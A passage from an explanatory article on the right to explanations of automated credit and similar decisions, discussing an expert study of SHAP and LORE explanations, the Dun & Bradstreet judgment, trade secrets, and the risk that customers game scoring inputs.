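- a pair of rules from LORE, one for the refusal and one for the opposite decision (four experts)

They assessed each type of explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgement depended largely on whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Only four experts assessed LORE, too few to show whether lawyers prefer rules to the other types of explanation.

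The experts gave similar answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. With only nine participants, this is weak evidence, but it would be worrying if it held more widely, because customers want explanations partly to find out whether the bank made a mistake. The result is also consistent with the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues that common explanation methods can't establish whether a particular decision was wrong.

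The study has two other limitations. State and colleagues assumed that the bank was truthful, and they designed the study before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so the experts could not apply the Court's criteria. A lawyer might now object more strongly to a LORE rule because the model hadn't applied it.

Software can provide more of what lawyers want if it draws on an organisation's records. State and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers and regulators defined 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions. The project's software covered eight of them with text based on an audit trail, including information about how the bank had collected the data. Methods such as SHAP and LORE can't provide that, because they examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

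Górski is more critical. He thinks technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally while the customer learns nothing useful. Surveys of banks partly support him. Banks tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, and they value explainability mainly because it helps their staff improve those models.

The justification Górski wants instead would suit Alex if the bank had a written policy on card utilisation. But Górski also thinks numerical weights are of no use to consumers, which is an overstatement. If the bank revealed that each open loan lowers the score by 4 points and each percentage point of utilisation lowers it by half a point, Alex could work out that moving a loan to the card might not help much. Most people would need an example to see this, so the bank should add one rather than withhold the numbers.

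In a 2026 systematic review, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so, SmarterArticles reports. They interpret the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as granting a genuine right to an explanation of the specific decision, however complex the processing. The explanation must also be useful, relevant and easy to understand. On that reading, a bank can't defend an unhelpful letter by arguing that its model is too complicated.

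### Why organisations say less

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for withholding information. A scoring formula can be expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy it. In several cases under the GDPR, European courts accepted that a company doesn't have to reveal enough for customers to recalculate their own scores. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. Górski notes that this decision had a separate rationale.

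In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice decided that a company that calls its method a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also decided that member states can't have a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

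Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. Both points are fair, and few people would go through such a procedure over a phone contract costing €10 a month. However, the procedure lets an independent person see the formula and compare it with the company's explanation, which the customer couldn't have done with a letter.

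The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. A bank that wanted to show Alex the record of Cara, the earlier applicant it refused, would have to consider Cara's rights as well. This may be one reason none of the laws requires explanations to include precedents.

Several companies can also share responsibility for a decision. One may build the model, another run it and a third act on the result, possibly without any of them knowing enough to explain the whole process. In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract, but only the credit agency knew how it had calculated the score.

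Organisations also worry that people will exploit what they learn. If Alex knew that the bank checks card balances on the first of the month, Alex could pay off the card the day before and borrow the money again soon after. Alex's score would rise, but the risk of lending to Alex wouldn't change. Paying the debt down permanently would probably make Alex a safer customer, so the bank has no good reason to hide that option. The danger of exploitation is greatest when an input is easy to change and only loosely connected to what the organisation cares about.

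Some people work full-time at getting around platforms' rules, so the Digital Services Act exempts platforms from sending a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. Lenders seem to have an easier time managing the risk that people will get around their rules. American banks have had to name their principal reasons for refusing credit for about 50 years, and they still rely heavily on credit scores.
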